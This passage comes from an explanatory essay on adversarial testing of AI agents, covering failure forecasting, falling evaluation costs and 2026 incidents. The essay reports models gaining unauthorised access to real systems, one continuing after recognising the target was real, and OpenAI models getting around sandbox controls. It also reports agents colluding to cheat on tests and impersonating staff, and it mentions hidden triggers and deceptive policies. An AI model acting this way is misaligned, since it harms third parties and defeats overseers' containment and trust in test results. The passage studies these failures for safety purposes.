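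The average error over that wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between the predicted and true values was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of just the top ten. The simpler method also had larger errors.

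The researchers ran a second test closer to the behaviour of agents. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 0.05. The average error was 0.14 when the small test had found no instructions that made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do with real tools.

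An adversary can also use forecasts to choose how to generate attacks. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could spend a budget on many attack queries from a small model or fewer from a larger one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

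The largest deployment in these experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond the evidence. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false when attackers adapt to the model. A hidden trigger would also defeat the forecast, because a thousand ordinary queries would not reveal it. For long agent episodes, the second step requires much more computation, because there is no single answer whose probability the developer can read directly from the model.

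### The falling price of a run

This testing is quickly getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman (2026) bases that average on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill in the full report, *The plunging price of thought*.

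Suppose a developer has $300,000 to spend on a search and each agent evaluation costs 10 cents. The table shows what the budget buys if the price falls 13-fold each year. The last row assumes, as in Christiano's illustration, that the first failure takes two runs to find and each later failure takes twice as many as the one before.

| | Now | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the budget buys | 3 million | 39 million | 6.6 billion |
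| Failure probability that random testing can rule out | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Failures found if each takes twice as many runs | 20 | 24 | 31 |

Random testing finds more failures in proportion to the fall in price. After three years, the search with doubling has about 2,200 times as many runs but finds only eleven more failures. A 13-fold annual fall in price adds $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7, extra failures a year, and the slower 4.7-fold fall adds about 2.2.

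Falling computing prices help an exhaustive search even less. Each extra observation with two possible values doubles the number of environments to search, so if prices kept falling 13-fold annually, the same budget would cover episodes about 3.7 observations longer each year. At that rate, going from 50 observations to 1,000 would take more than 250 years. A developer who wants guarantees for long episodes therefore can't rely on cheaper computing alone and needs a more efficient way to search.

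The price of a benchmark score is also a rough guide to the price of an agent evaluation. Much of the saving comes from switching to newer, cheaper models that reach the same score. A developer can switch the adversary or an automated judge, but not the policy under test, because a different model would have different weak points. Human judges and test tracks don't get 13 times cheaper each year either. One reader of the article, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

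Lower prices also increase use. If people run an agent 13 times as often because it is 13 times cheaper, its failure probability has to fall 13-fold to keep the expected number of failures the same. Demonstrating that reduction takes 13 times as many test runs, which at the lower price cost the same in total as the original test.

### When the test itself does harm

Most of the theory of adversarial training assumes that failures during the search are harmless. Events at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 showed that this assumption can be false for agents that use computers.

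Both companies were testing how well their models could break into computer systems. These tests were not adversarial training, but they also involved running a policy in a constructed situation and judging the outcome. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

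The three models involved behaved differently as evidence accumulated that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
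- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It cautiously notes that the newest model behaved best, but three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. Mythos 5's reasoning is relevant to the problem of hidden triggers because the model judged the same action acceptable in a test but unacceptable in the real world, and then mistook the real world for a test. Hubinger's deceptive policy behaves well when it believes it is being tested, but that belief made Mythos 5 behave worse, so a developer can't assume that models always behave better when they think they are being tested.

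The OpenAI incident, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, went further because the models broke through the barrier themselves. According to OpenAI's later technical report, models in an isolated test environment got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then attacked the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A highly capable unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol were together responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

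Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) summarises an outside investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used a shared message board to cooperate on cheating, and about 700 took part in an attack meant to obtain the test answers. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the company missed this and later chances to stop the activity. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of what went wrong.

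In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access by one of Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, without reaching any private data. The agents were taking part in an outside company's alignment evaluation, which was meant to reveal bad behaviour but also exposed Epoch, a third party, to it.

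These incidents are rare per run, but adversarial training needs many runs. Anthropic's six cases in 141,006 runs are about one in 23,500. At that rate, the 315,000 games in the earlier example of Christiano's method would include about 13 intrusions into real systems. The rate would not carry over directly, since it depended on a particular mistake in the set-up and four of the six runs came from one scenario. But an adversary searches for situations where the policy does harm, so if the barrier fails, the consequences could well be worse than in an ordinary test.

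The basic loop also assumes that the catastrophe oracle judges each run before the next one starts. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but nobody noticed it until the review in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either. To satisfy the loop's assumption, a developer has to pay for secure test environments and for monitoring during each run, and a count of agent evaluations does not include those costs.

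Searching for failures with the normal safeguards on would be less dangerous. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, and OpenAI says its production monitoring would have detected the attack as unsafe. Both companies had switched these protections off to measure what the models themselves could do. With the safeguards on, the search would miss any model failure they caught, and those failures would matter again if an attacker got around the safeguards.
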